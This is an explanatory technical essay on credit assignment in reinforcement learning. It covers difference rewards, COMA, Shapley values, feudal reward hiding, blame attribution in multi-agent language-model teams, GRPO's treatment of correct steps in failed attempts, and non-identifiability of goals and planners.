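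Forgiveness makes sense only if the partner will improve. If the column agent will always play at random, C is the row agent's best choice, and a learner that keeps trying A loses points. Panait and colleagues accept that a robust solution is sometimes preferable to the best one.

Lenience does not help in the van example. Unless the driver is perfectly consistent, every call sometimes gets the van home, so a navigator who remembers only successes rates correct and wrong calls equally. Once the navigator starts counting failures, correct calls again look worse than wrong ones if the driver obeys only 30 per cent of the time. If the driver is learning too, lenience cannot lead them to a better convention, because wrong calls that the driver disobeys get the van home just as reliably as correct calls that the driver obeys.

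### Measuring one part's contribution

Another family of remedies changes the reward itself. Instead of paying every part for the whole result, the evaluator estimates each part's counterfactual credit. The simplest version is the difference reward:

D = G(what happened) − G(the same, but with this part's action replaced by a default)

Suppose ten vans share a reward equal to the team's score G, the number of vans that get home. Each gets home half the time, so G averages 5. One navigator names the right road, the driver follows it, and their van gets home, but only three of the other nine do. G is 4, which is below average, so the shared reward punishes this navigator. The difference reward D subtracts from G the score expected if the navigator had taken a default action, here staying silent. The driver would then pick a road at random and get home half the time, so the expected score is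 3 + 0.5 and D = 4 − 3.5 = +0.5. The other nine vans cancel out of D. Under the shared reward, the number of them that get home has a standard deviation of 1.5, while the navigator's own van can add at most 1.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, measured how much difference rewards help. They simulated 168 agents who each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the group when six agents came, and much less when it was crowded. The agents took 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement with a shared reward, and were more than 30 times as fast with difference rewards. When only one night had any value, difference rewards made them five times as fast.

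The researchers also tried dividing each night's value equally among those who attended. The group did badly and got worse over time. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, the group's weekly score was 3.25 with the equal split, 6.01 with the shared reward and 13.05 with difference rewards. The best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, but an agent rewarded by an equal split has no reason to join the 132.

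Difference rewards avoid this problem because a change in one agent's action raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's score. Wolpert and colleagues call such rewards factored. The property holds because the term subtracted from the team's score doesn't depend on what the agent did.

The default action can be hard to choose, and someone has to work out the score it would have produced. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both difficulties with a method called COMA. They train a network, the critic, to predict the team's return Q for any combination of actions. They then compare each agent's action with the average of what that agent might have done, holding its partners' actions fixed:

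Aᵢ = Q(u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) · Q(u with agent i playing u′ instead)

Here u is the combination of actions the team took, and πᵢ(u′) is the probability that agent i would have played u′. In battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was a separate agent with a narrow field of view, COMA did better on average than similar methods without this comparison.

When both agents in the climbing game are still choosing at random, the row agent may play A while the column agent plays B, for a score of −30. With the column agent held at B, the row agent's three options would earn −30, 7 and 0, an average of −7.7, so its advantage is −30 + 7.7 = −22.3. With the row agent held at A, the column agent's options average −6.3, so its advantage is −23.7. COMA gives both actions negative advantages, although the row agent played its half of the best pair. Averaged over all of the column agent's choices, the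 row agent's advantages are −2.9 for A, −2.2 for B and +5.1 for C, so the row agent still learns to play C.

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, divide the score by asking what each part adds to every possible subset of the others. For part i in a team N of m parts, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S act and defaults replace the rest. Zhang's survey of credit assignment includes methods that divide a language model's reward this way. The computation grows quickly with the number of parts, since ten parts have 1,024 subsets.

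With two parts, the formula averages two comparisons. Suppose the navigator names the right road, the driver does the opposite, and a coin toss replaces any missing part. The van gets home half the time with neither part, with the navigator alone or with the driver alone, and never with both. The navigator's share is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0.5) = −0.25, and so is the driver's. When the navigator names the wrong road and the driver does the opposite, each gets +0.25.

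### Why better measurement can leave the reversal in place

All three methods reward the navigator for a wrong instruction when the driver disobeys it and the van gets home. If the driver usually does the opposite of what the navigator says, a wrong instruction helps the van get home, so an accurate measure of the navigator's contribution has to be positive.

When the driver usually disobeys, the navigator's right calls can earn less on average than its wrong ones. Suppose the driver obeys 30 per cent of the time and the trainer uses the difference reward with silence as the default. A right call earns +0.5 on 30 per cent of trips and −0.5 on the rest, an average of −0.2. A wrong call averages +0.2. The gap is −0.4, which equals the navigator's Youden index under the shared reward. With coin tosses as defaults, the Shapley shares average −0.1 for a right call and +0.1 for a wrong one, a gap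 of −0.2.

Subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action can't change which action does better on average. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states generally that every reward of this form is factored, and Foerster and colleagues make the same point about COMA's baseline, whose expected contribution to the update is zero. This is usually an advantage, since the correction can't turn an agent away from the right action, but it also can't fix a shared reward that favors the wrong one. In the ten-van fleet, where the shared reward is so noisy that the navigator barely learns, difference rewards would only make the navigator learn to name the wrong road faster.

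The exception is a Shapley calculation in which an obedient driver, rather than a coin toss, stands in for the missing driver. On the trip with the right call and the disobedient driver, the navigator's share becomes ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 0.5) = 0, and the driver's is −0.5. Across all four kinds of trip, right calls earn the navigator d more than wrong ones on average. Since d is never negative, the reversal is gone for the navigator. The new default specifies what the driver was supposed to do, which the arrival record could not show. The trainer now judges the navigator partly by how the call would have turned out with a competent partner.

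### Rewarding each part for its own task

A more direct approach is to stop judging the driver by arrivals. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) proposed a hierarchy in which managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for those below them. Under a rule they call reward hiding, a manager rewards a subordinate for doing as told "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". A subordinate is therefore rewarded for faithfully carrying out a bad plan, but not for achieving the larger goal by ignoring the order. Only the top manager learns from the outside result.

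In the van, the driver now earns 1 for following an instruction and 0 for doing the opposite, so the driver's Youden index is 1 however bad the navigator is. The navigator still learns from arrivals. At the start, the navigator is right 40 per cent of the time and the driver obeys 30 per cent of instructions. Under the shared reward, these levels led to a navigator who gave wrong instructions and a driver who disobeyed them. With the new reward, the driver obeys 90 per cent of instructions after about 17 trips. The navigator's accuracy first falls to about 35 per cent, because the driver is still disobeying most instructions, then passes 90 per cent after about 28 trips.

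The trainer had to correct only the driver's reward, because once the driver obeys reliably, arrivals are a good guide to whether the navigator's calls were right. To make the correction, the trainer needed a record of what the navigator said and which way the driver turned, but no map showing which road was right.

This works when someone can say in advance what counts as carrying out an order. In the feudal scheme described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), the designer fixes the set of commands and the reward for satisfying each one before learning starts. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the idea to teams of agents. A manager might send a worker one of three messages, each naming an object in a room, and the worker gets more reward the closer it gets to that object. The workers can calculate this reward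 themselves, while the manager's reward comes from the team's real task. Such a rule would be much harder to write for an instruction like "find out why the customers are leaving".

Reward hiding also wastes what the subordinate knows. If the driver can see a "road closed" sign that the navigator can't, disobeying is sometimes right, but the new reward trains the driver not to do it. With a navigator who is right 70 per cent of the time, a perfectly obedient driver gets home on 70 per cent of trips, even if the driver could have got home on all of them by reading the signs. The trainer has to decide whether it matters more that each part works with any competent partner or that the whole crew performs as well as possible with its current members.

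### Tracing failures in teams of language models

Teams of language-model agents have a version of the van's problem. One agent plans while others browse the web or write code, and the evaluator usually sees only whether the final answer is right or wrong. Most research has been on single models. Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, includes 56 core credit-assignment methods, four of which are for several agents. Seven of the 42 papers it examined in full try to account for how one agent's action changes what the others do.

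Unlike the van's trainer, someone running such a team usually has a log of everything the agents said, and could in principle use it to find the agent responsible and punish only that one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can find that agent. They collected 184 failed attempts from 127 teams, most of which an algorithm had assembled for a particular question. Three experts then marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success once the later steps were adjusted to match.

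The best method for naming the responsible agent gave a model the whole log at once, and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Random guessing scored 29 per cent on the automatically assembled teams and 12 per cent on the one team designed by hand. The best method for finding the exact step went through the log one step at a time, and was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the automatically assembled teams, when the model didn't have the correct answer to the original question, all three methods tested were worse than random guessing at finding the step, although with 126 logs the differences could be due to chance.

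Most of these results come from GPT-4o, and the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, and newer methods for the task have appeared, including RAFFLES (2025), which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what is possible now. The findings about human judgement may stay relevant for longer. The three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own verdicts. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was serious enough to have caused the failure.

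How accurate does blame have to be before it is safe to train on? The van gives a simple answer for a team of two. Suppose the trainer punishes one part after each failure and picks the guilty one with probability q. The trainer punishes a right call when the driver disobeys and the blame is misplaced, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − q). The trainer punishes a wrong call when the driver obeys and the blame is correct, which has probability dq. The navigator's index is the second minus the first:

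J = dq − (1 − d)(1 − q) = q + d − 1

If the trainer traces every mistake correctly, J equals d and the reversal disappears. If it assigns blame by coin toss, J is d − 0.5, which has the same sign as under the shared reward. Between these cases, J is positive only if the trainer identifies the part at fault more often than the driver disobeys, so beating chance isn't enough. With a driver who disobeys 70 per cent of the time, the benchmark's 53.5 per cent accuracy would leave J at about −0.17, and the navigator would still get worse. That accuracy is further above chance in the benchmark than it would be in the van, because the benchmark's teams mostly had more than two members.

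Blame can be more reliable in aggregate than in individual cases. When Zhang and colleagues added up the verdicts for the hand-designed team, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that had made the most decisive errors. Such totals help an engineer decide what to repair, but they are less useful for training, where each verdict changes a particular agent's behaviour in a particular situation.

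Another option is to have a language model score each agent during the task. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, gave a model pairs of situations from a cooperative task and asked which was better from one agent's point of view. Lin trained a scoring function on the answers and rewarded each agent for moving to a higher-scoring situation. If the model's answers about the same pair are inconsistent, the two situations end up with similar scores, so moving between them gives almost no reward instead of a misleading one. In two grid worlds and a task with moving pistons, agents trained this way learned faster than with the usual alternatives. But if the model consistently picks the wrong situation, agents get a strong reward for reaching it.

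## Correct steps inside failed attempts

A single model can have the same problem as a team, because a long attempt consists of many steps and the reward for each step depends on the ones after it. When an attempt fails, the update penalizes the sound steps along with the mistake, as it did with the chess program's good opening.

### How GRPO scores an attempt

GRPO, the method in the experiments with flipped test results, is the usual starting point for training language models on long tasks. Its full name is group relative policy optimization. One update works as follows:

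1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. The evaluator scores each final answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score μ from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation σ, so that attempt i has the advantage Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.
4. Every token the model wrote in attempt i receives the advantage Aᵢ.

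If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token of an attempt must receive the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. GRPO therefore compares whole attempts, not the steps within them. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and, as *ProCAP* (2026) notes, the outcome provides no training signal.

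### A sound step before a mistake

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has to multiply 5 by 4 and add 3. The model writes 20 and then 23 in one attempt, and 20 and then 24 in another. The "20" is correct both times, but the update from the second attempt makes it less likely.

With only these two attempts in the group, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the two updates to "20" cancel. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows more generally that when several attempts begin with the same text, the net credit for that text depends on the average score of the attempts that share it. If three of the four attempts that share an opening succeed, and the group's average is one half, the opening receives positive net credit despite the penalty from the fourth. Once an attempt has diverged from all the others, however, the credit for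 its remaining steps depends only on its own final score. A correct step on turn 40 will often appear in just one attempt, and if that attempt fails, no other attempt offsets the penalty.

*TAPO* (2026) describes the penalty on useful tool calls in failed attempts as a bias in GRPO. Over many attempts, the penalty is closer to noise, because the same call also appears in successful attempts and gains credit there. These errors should therefore average out under the usual conditions.

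A trainer can also make the opposite mistake and reward unhelpful steps in a successful attempt. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that completed its task in 34 steps, 15 of which it spent repeatedly examining the same fridge. GRPO rewards all 34 steps, including those 15.

Finer comparisons don't always help. The GiGPO method compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two attempts in a simulated online shop that reached the same product page and clicked the requested flavour. One bought the product after 8 steps, while the other went back to the search results first and took 23. GiGPO gave the click a score of +3.33 in the quick attempt and −1.51 in the slow one, although the click was correct and the purchase succeeded both times. The method gives less weight to later rewards, so the detour after the click lowered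 the click's score.

### Tool calls with negative credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) examines what happens when such penalties build up on a whole class of steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems and let it write and run Python code. Its validation accuracy peaked at 39.0 per cent after 200 updates and fell to 26.6 per cent after 500, well below the 35 per cent of a reference model without tools.

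The model kept using tools, making at least one call in 68 per cent of attempts during the first 200 updates and in 72 per cent during the next 300. But the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4 to 48.4 per cent.

To explain the decline, the researchers added up the advantages of all the tokens that formed tool calls. They used a common variant of GRPO in which an attempt counts once for each of its turns when the program computes the average and the standard deviation. For a group with both right and wrong answers, the total is

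√(M⁺M⁻) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

where M⁺ and M⁻ are the numbers of turns in the right and wrong attempts, and m⁺ and m⁻ are their average numbers of tool tokens per turn. The total is negative exactly when the wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn. The share of attempts that succeed affects its size but not its sign.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem. Three are right and use 2 turns and 20 tool tokens each. The fourth is wrong and uses 4 turns and 100 tool tokens. Six of the ten turns belong to right attempts, so the average reward across turns is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

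| | Turns | Tool tokens | Advantage of each token | Summed tool credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three right attempts | 6 | 60 | +0.82 | +49 |
| One wrong attempt | 4 | 100 | −1.22 | −122 |
| Whole group | 10 | 160 | | −73 |

Three attempts in four succeeded, and all three used the tool, yet the advantages for tool calls add up to about −73. Standard GRPO, which counts each attempt once, gives successful attempts an advantage of +0.58 and failed ones −1.73. The total for tool calls is then even lower, at about −139, so counting by turns does not explain the negative total.

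In the training run, wrong attempts averaged 24 more tool tokens per turn than right ones during the first 200 updates, and 122 more after that. The total was negative in 404 of the 500 batches.

Whether a model learns to call a tool in a given situation depends on how calls compare with the alternatives there. A negative total is not the same as a negative Youden's index, so it does not by itself teach the model to avoid tools. Every attempt in the group above used a tool, so the group provides no evidence about working without one. This may be why the model kept calling tools throughout the decline.

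The penalties may instead have damaged the way the model wrote its calls. Most of the calls it samples are in its usual form, and making that form less likely makes forms it did not sample more likely, including broken code. Penalizing broken calls would counteract this, but a group of eight attempts may not contain any. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect, in which penalizing wrong answers can also make right answers less likely. It reports that softer penalties on selected tokens improved models of up to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools and derives that the harm grows when wrong attempts closely resemble right ones. A good call in a failed attempt can be nearly identical to a good call in a successful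 one.

### Length and retries

The average credit for tool tokens also depends on how the training program averages over a batch. Many programs give every token equal weight, so an attempt of 1,000 tokens counts five times as much as one of 200. Suppose the three right attempts above have 200 tokens each, the wrong one has 1,000, and tool tokens make up a tenth of every attempt. Weighting attempts equally gives an average tool credit of (3 × 0.082 − 0.122) / 4 ≈ +0.03, while weighting tokens equally gives (600 × 0.082 − 1,000 × 0.122) / 1,600 ≈ −0.05.

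The researchers calculated both averages for all 500 batches. In 368 of them, or 73.6 per cent, tool credit was positive when attempts were weighted equally but negative when tokens were. The reverse happened in five. Weighting tokens equally instead of attempts raised the share of batches with negative tool credit from 8.2 to 80.8 per cent. These figures come from reweighting existing batches from a single training run, so they don't show whether a model trained with equally weighted attempts would have avoided the decline.

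Failed calls make wrong attempts longer. In tests at the end of the run, when the model's first call failed, it made another call on the next turn 89 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the first call succeeded. It then wrote a median of 2,048 more tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. If the final answer is wrong, the update penalizes every retry, including any that repaired the code.

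Retries also raise the number of tool tokens per turn. Each attempt in this setup ends with a turn that answers without making a call, so a two-turn attempt has a call in half its turns and a four-turn attempt in three-quarters. Even if every call in the worked group had the same 20 tokens, the wrong attempt would average 15 tool tokens per turn, compared with 10 in the right ones, and the total would be about −24.

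This suggests a feedback loop in which broken calls lead to retries, retries increase the penalty on calls, and the penalty produces more broken calls. The average number of calls per attempt rose from 1.13 to 2.03 in wrong attempts and stayed near 1.15 in right ones. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit if something else had broken the calls first.

### Correcting the average

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a remedy called TACA, which changes training in three ways. When the average advantage of a group's tool tokens is negative, TACA adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the average to zero. It also compares the rewards of attempts that used a tool with those of attempts that answered directly, and adjusts the tokens that open a call or an answer to favor whichever did better. Finally, it stores tool calls from attempts with right answers and keeps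 training the model to reproduce them.

TACA raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate in the simulated shop from 56.8 to 67.2 per cent, while GiGPO reached 65.0 per cent. The same model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6 to 33.2 per cent, and three other models gained 1.6 to 3.6 points. A coding score rose from 42.0 to 53.7, but more than half of the gain came from one of four problem sources, where the score doubled from 25 to 50. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by about 3 points. The researchers left variation between training seeds for later work, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

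Forcing average tool credit to be non-negative could also protect bad calls. In the worked group the average is −73 / 160 ≈ −0.46, so TACA adds 0.46 to every tool token. Tokens in the wrong attempt go from −1.22 to −0.77, so a useless call there receives a smaller penalty. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this step can't turn the penalty into a reward, because it never adds more than the size of the penalty.

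The two are equal when only the wrong attempts used tools. Suppose two attempts answer directly and are right, while two others run code and are wrong. TACA's first change then removes the entire penalty on the code, even though the evidence against using the tool is strongest in this case. The comparison between tool use and direct answers restores some of the penalty, but only on the tokens that open the call, so the faulty code inside the call receives none.

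Bad calls in successful attempts get even more credit. If one of the three right attempts included a call that crashed, the call's tokens now get +1.28 instead of +0.82. TACA may also store that call for the model to imitate, since the rule for storing calls depends on the final answer and not on whether the code ran. During the first 100 updates, 86 per cent of TACA's calls ran successfully, compared with 79 per cent for a rival method. This is fairly reassuring, but the rival had almost stopped using tools, with 730 calls to TACA's 54,924, and code can run successfully without helping to solve the problem.

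### Replacing the first wrong step

TACA does not look for the step that caused a failure. Doing so could help, because failed attempts contain a lot of usable reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, all with wrong final answers. The fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67 per cent on a mathematics competition, and fell 5 to 10 per cent short of a model trained on the same number of right attempts. Part of the gain must come from imitating a stronger model, regardless of its mistakes. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) proves, for a simplified learner, that crediting partly correct steps in failed attempts speeds up learning compared with GRPO.

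In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct find its own mistakes. The model compared one of its failed attempts with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a single step to replace it, typically in fewer than 200 tokens. Yang and colleagues then let the model continue from different points in the attempt, using 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed 128 times in a row.

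| Where the model continued from | Successful continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the problem | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the first wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| After a replacement step written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement step written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

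Replacing one step raised the success rate about 22-fold. The first two rows show that keeping the correct steps and dropping the mistake was no better than starting over. The model could find no error in those steps, but they brought it no closer to a solution it could finish.

The method relies heavily on the reference solution. Yang and colleagues discarded replacement steps that contained the final answer, but a replacement can still pass on the key idea of a proof. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of locating the mistake from the benefit of a good hint.

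For training, Yang and colleagues kept 1,076 problems on which a replacement had led to at least one right answer. They fine-tuned the model on the steps before the mistake followed by the replacement, and then ran ordinary GRPO. The fine-tuning strengthens the correct steps that GRPO would have penalized. In a comparison on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after this fine-tuning, but only 162 when they left out the steps before the mistake. Including the rest of the successful solution reduced the number solved to 111, perhaps because the model then explored less.

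The final model scored 25.6 per cent on a set of 40 olympiad problems, nearly 14 points above the original model. Most of that gain came from GRPO, which reached 23.5 per cent without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning raised the average score across four benchmarks from 32.0 to 34.9 per cent. It helped more on the training problems, where the average reward rose from 13.5 to 28.8 per cent. When training began, more than 80 per cent of the groups on such problems contained no successful attempt, so GRPO gave the correct steps in those groups neither positive nor negative credit.

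### Testing a suspected turning point

Browsing and shopping tasks often have no reference solution to compare an agent's attempt with. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead test a suspected turning point by replaying it. Their method, PROVER, applies to groups in which one to three of eight attempts succeed. A language model acting as judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks out a stretch of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The training program restores the environment to its state just before that stretch and lets the agent continue eight times, then does the same from the state just after it. The success rate from after the stretch minus the rate from before it estimates how much the stretch helped. If the result is positive, the program adds it to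 the advantage of the tokens in that stretch.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeeded. Jung and colleagues subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight continuations succeed from before the stretch and six of eight succeed from after it, the success rate rises by 0.5. This is added to the advantage, so the tokens in the stretch get 1.25.

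They trained two small models on household tasks, online shopping and questions that required searching. The table shows average scores across the three.

| Training method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER uses | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| A judge's verdicts used directly as credit | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

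The second row rules out extra practice as the explanation for PROVER's advantage. Choosing the stretch well also matters. When Jung and colleagues picked stretches at random and tested them in the same way, the larger model averaged 59.7, no better than GRPO. On the search task, 19.5 per cent of the random stretches had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5 per cent of the judge's choices. PROVER generated between 2 and 17 per cent more text than GRPO. The reported margins of error come from repeated evaluations, and results could vary more between training runs.

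Eight continuations give a rough estimate. If a stretch makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time either way, the estimate will still often be positive by luck. PROVER keeps the positive estimates and ignores the negative ones, so such a stretch would gain about 0.10 on average. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

PROVER also leaves the penalties in failed attempts unchanged, so a good decision that it strengthens when it leads to success still gets the full negative advantage in a failed attempt. The program could test stretches of failed attempts in the same way, but it would have to generate more continuations. Another method in the study tested fixed points in every successful attempt, and on household tasks it generated 74 per cent more text than PROVER.

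Continuations measure how useful a step is to the current agent, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model that starts a rigorous derivation on a four-option multiple-choice question finishes it correctly only 10 per cent of the time, while a guess is right 25 per cent of the time. Fresh continuations would accurately show that starting the derivation lowers the chance of success, for the same reason that an accurate measure of the navigator's contribution favors wrong calls when the driver usually disobeys.

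### Why whole-attempt rewards still produce strong models

The argument against worrying about penalties for correct steps is that training works despite them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the training of DeepSeek-R1 that rewards for final answers, with a small bonus for correct formatting, are enough for a model to discover good reasoning strategies.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) explains why with a proof. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning ends in a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average if α is larger than β. The difference α − β is Youden's index for the reasoning, so this is the same condition as before. It holds for most mathematics problems with a numerical answer, because flawed reasoning seldom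 reaches the right number by accident. It fails for the multiple-choice model above. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that check solutions. Training them on the final verdict teaches them to recognize faulty steps when the steps largely determine the outcome, but may not when the steps and the outcome are only loosely linked.

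In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics using only updates that penalized wrong attempts. The models improved, and often matched or beat models trained with GRPO, which suggests that the penalties did not mainly destroy sound steps. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result. A plausible reason is that a capable model has many good alternatives, so probability taken from a wrong attempt often goes to a better one.

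That would also explain where the result weakens. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on failures alone worked about as well as training on successes alone when the model was already strong at the task. On logic puzzles where the model was weak, training on successes consistently did better.

Task length matters even when correct steps have the advantage. Suppose every step has a 95 per cent chance of being correct and one error ruins the attempt. If ten steps remain after a correct first step, the attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so the step's index is 0.60. If a hundred remain, it succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, and the index is 0.006. The index still has the right sign, but more than 99 per cent of correct first steps end in failure. Even when all eight attempts in a group start correctly, about 95 per cent of such groups contain no success to learn from.

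*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover the relevant situations, learning from outcomes instead of feedback on each step increases the data needed by at most a factor that is polynomial in the length of the task. That factor can still be large. In a software-engineering setup that Zhang mentions, agents averaged about 64 turns per attempt. If the factor grew with the square of the number of turns, learning from outcomes there could take about 4,000 times as much data.

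## When the record cannot show who deserves credit

Sometimes two explanations of which part caused what predict exactly the same data, so no number of further attempts can show which one is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

The van's trainer has this problem when the record shows only whether the van got home. A navigator who is right on 80 per cent of trips and a driver who obeys on 90 per cent get home 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the time. A navigator who is right on 20 per cent of trips and a driver who obeys on 10 per cent also get home 74 per cent of the time. If all four learn at the same speed from average updates, the two crews' arrival rates stay equal throughout training, although only the first crew learns to do its job properly.

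### Two worlds with the same log

Even a log of every action and reward may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with a small example. A hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, the agent always sees the same text, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose a coin flip determines where an agent sends a request: to the main server on heads, or to the backup on tails. Every request succeeds, and the log doesn't record the result of the flip. The main server may always work while the backup works only on tails, or the backup may always work while the main server works only on heads.

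| Coin | Server used | Reward | Reward from the other server, if the main one always works | Reward from the other server, if the backup always works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Main | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average effect of using the main server instead of the backup | | | +1/2 | −1/2 |

In both worlds, half the log entries are successful requests to the main server and half are successful requests to the backup. The worlds differ only in what would have happened to requests that nobody sent. Zhang concludes that no method can distinguish the two worlds using only the text, the action and the outcome.

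Adding the coin's result to the log would not be enough, because the log would still contain no requests to the backup on heads and none to the main server on tails. The agent would have to choose a server at random, independently of the coin. If the main server is the reliable one, requests to it would then always succeed, and requests to the backup would succeed half the time. If the backup is the reliable one, the rates would be reversed.

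A learner that samples its own actions usually gets this kind of evidence automatically, which is one reason crude outcome rewards work as well as they do. The danger is greater with logs of work by people or other models, who may have acted on information missing from the log.

### Going back and trying the other action

The most direct way to separate the two worlds is to return to a moment when the coin showed heads and use the backup instead. If the request fails, the main server is the reliable one. Zhang also proves a general result of this kind. The quantity to estimate is

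Δ = E[R(action taken) − R(reference action) | same starting state, same continuation]

where R is the final reward and the reference action is whatever the evaluator has chosen as the alternative. The average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of Δ under these conditions:

- The program restores everything that affects the result, including anything missing from the log.
- Both actions are possible in the restored state and have a consistent meaning there.
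- Both branches continue with the same policy, time limit, scoring and sources of chance.
- The states and actions tested come from the range of cases that the estimate is meant to describe.

The credit a call deserves is defined partly by what happens after it, so changing what happens next changes the credit. If the trainer returns a van to the fork and tries both of the navigator's possible calls, the wrong call does better with a driver who usually disobeys, and the right call does better with an obedient driver. Both results are correct, and the trainer can't learn from replaying the trip which driver to use for judging the navigator.

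A program can easily restore the state of a simulated household or shop, but restoring the state is much harder when an agent acts in the world. A web page may have changed since the agent last loaded it, a service may have started refusing requests, and a customer will remember the answer they have already heard. Agents also see only part of what matters. They learn about a database through query results, and they can't inspect the reasoning of the other agents they work with. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 19 propose a method that explicitly deals with limited replay and 10 propose one that deals with hidden state.

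Even a single model can be hard to restore to an exact earlier state. Feeding it the same text again doesn't necessarily restore its stored intermediate calculations or the state of its random-number generator. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results differ when nothing has been deliberately changed.

Some methods avoid replays by asking a language model to predict how the attempt would have gone with a different step. In the server example, a language model with only the log would have to give the same answer in both worlds, and it would be wrong in at least one of them. General knowledge about servers could improve its answer, but the answer would then come from that knowledge rather than from the log. Zhang treats such estimates as substitutes for causal credit unless someone has checked them against real replays.

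### A goal and a planner that are both reversed

The components of a single agent can include a goal and the reasoning that turns the goal into behaviour. Even a complete record of the behaviour may not show which of these deserves credit.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe a person as a goal R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns the goal into behaviour π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't add anything.

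Consider a navigator who always names the road to the depot. All of these accounts fit:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the depot | Makes the best call for the goal |
| Stay away from the depot | Makes the worst call for the goal |
| None | Makes these calls whatever the goal is |
| Make exactly these calls | Makes the best call for the goal |

The account with no goal also shows why every possible goal fits. An observer can pick any goal at all and pair it with a planner that ignores it. The account in which the navigator wants to stay away from the depot is an example of a more general reversal. If −p is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then

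(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A perverse planner with a bad goal therefore behaves exactly like a competent planner with a good one, because its two errors cancel. The same thing happens when a navigator names the wrong road and the driver does the opposite of what the navigator says.

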